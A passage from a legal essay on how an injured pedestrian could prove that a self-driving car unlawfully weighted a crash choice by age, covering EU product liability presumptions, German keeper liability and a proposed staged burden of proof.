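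Under the directive, if an injured person presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage the person suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

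A court could decide either way on whether a breach of the ban on weighting would trigger the presumption about safety requirements. A manufacturer could argue that the ban protects equality, not safety, because the car would have endangered somebody whichever way it went. The old man could reply that the ban is in a vehicle safety regulation, in a section on protecting human life, and that a car that obeyed it would not have hit him. His argument seems better.

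The old man may never need to make it, because section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act generally requires a vehicle's keeper to compensate anyone the vehicle injures, whoever was at fault. He can therefore recover his losses without asking why the car hit him rather than someone else. The keeper's insurer has more reason to investigate, because it may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer. People whom the car repeatedly put at slightly higher risk but never hit have no injury to claim for, so only an authority can protect them.

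### Who should have to prove it

The manufacturer holds the software, the recordings and the simulator, so it will nearly always win if the injured person has to prove that the car used age. Requiring the manufacturer to prove that age played no part would amount to strict liability for every end-to-end car, because no available method can prove this for a large network. The manufacturer may then lose even when its car is neutral.

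The burden of proof should instead shift in stages. First, the injured person or the authority would only have to show that the car probably had a choice between people. The manufacturer would then have to provide a replay that an independent investigator can repeat. If changing the pedestrian changed the outcome, the manufacturer would have to prove that the reason was permitted. If the outcome stayed the same, even after a swap, the injured person or the authority would need further evidence.

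A manufacturer that had not kept the recording or the software would face a presumption that age affected the choice. This gives it a reason to store both, which costs much less than losing the case. The presumption should not apply if the data were lost for reasons outside the manufacturer's control, such as a fire. Such losses should be uncommon, because the regulation already requires a passenger car's records to survive a severe impact.
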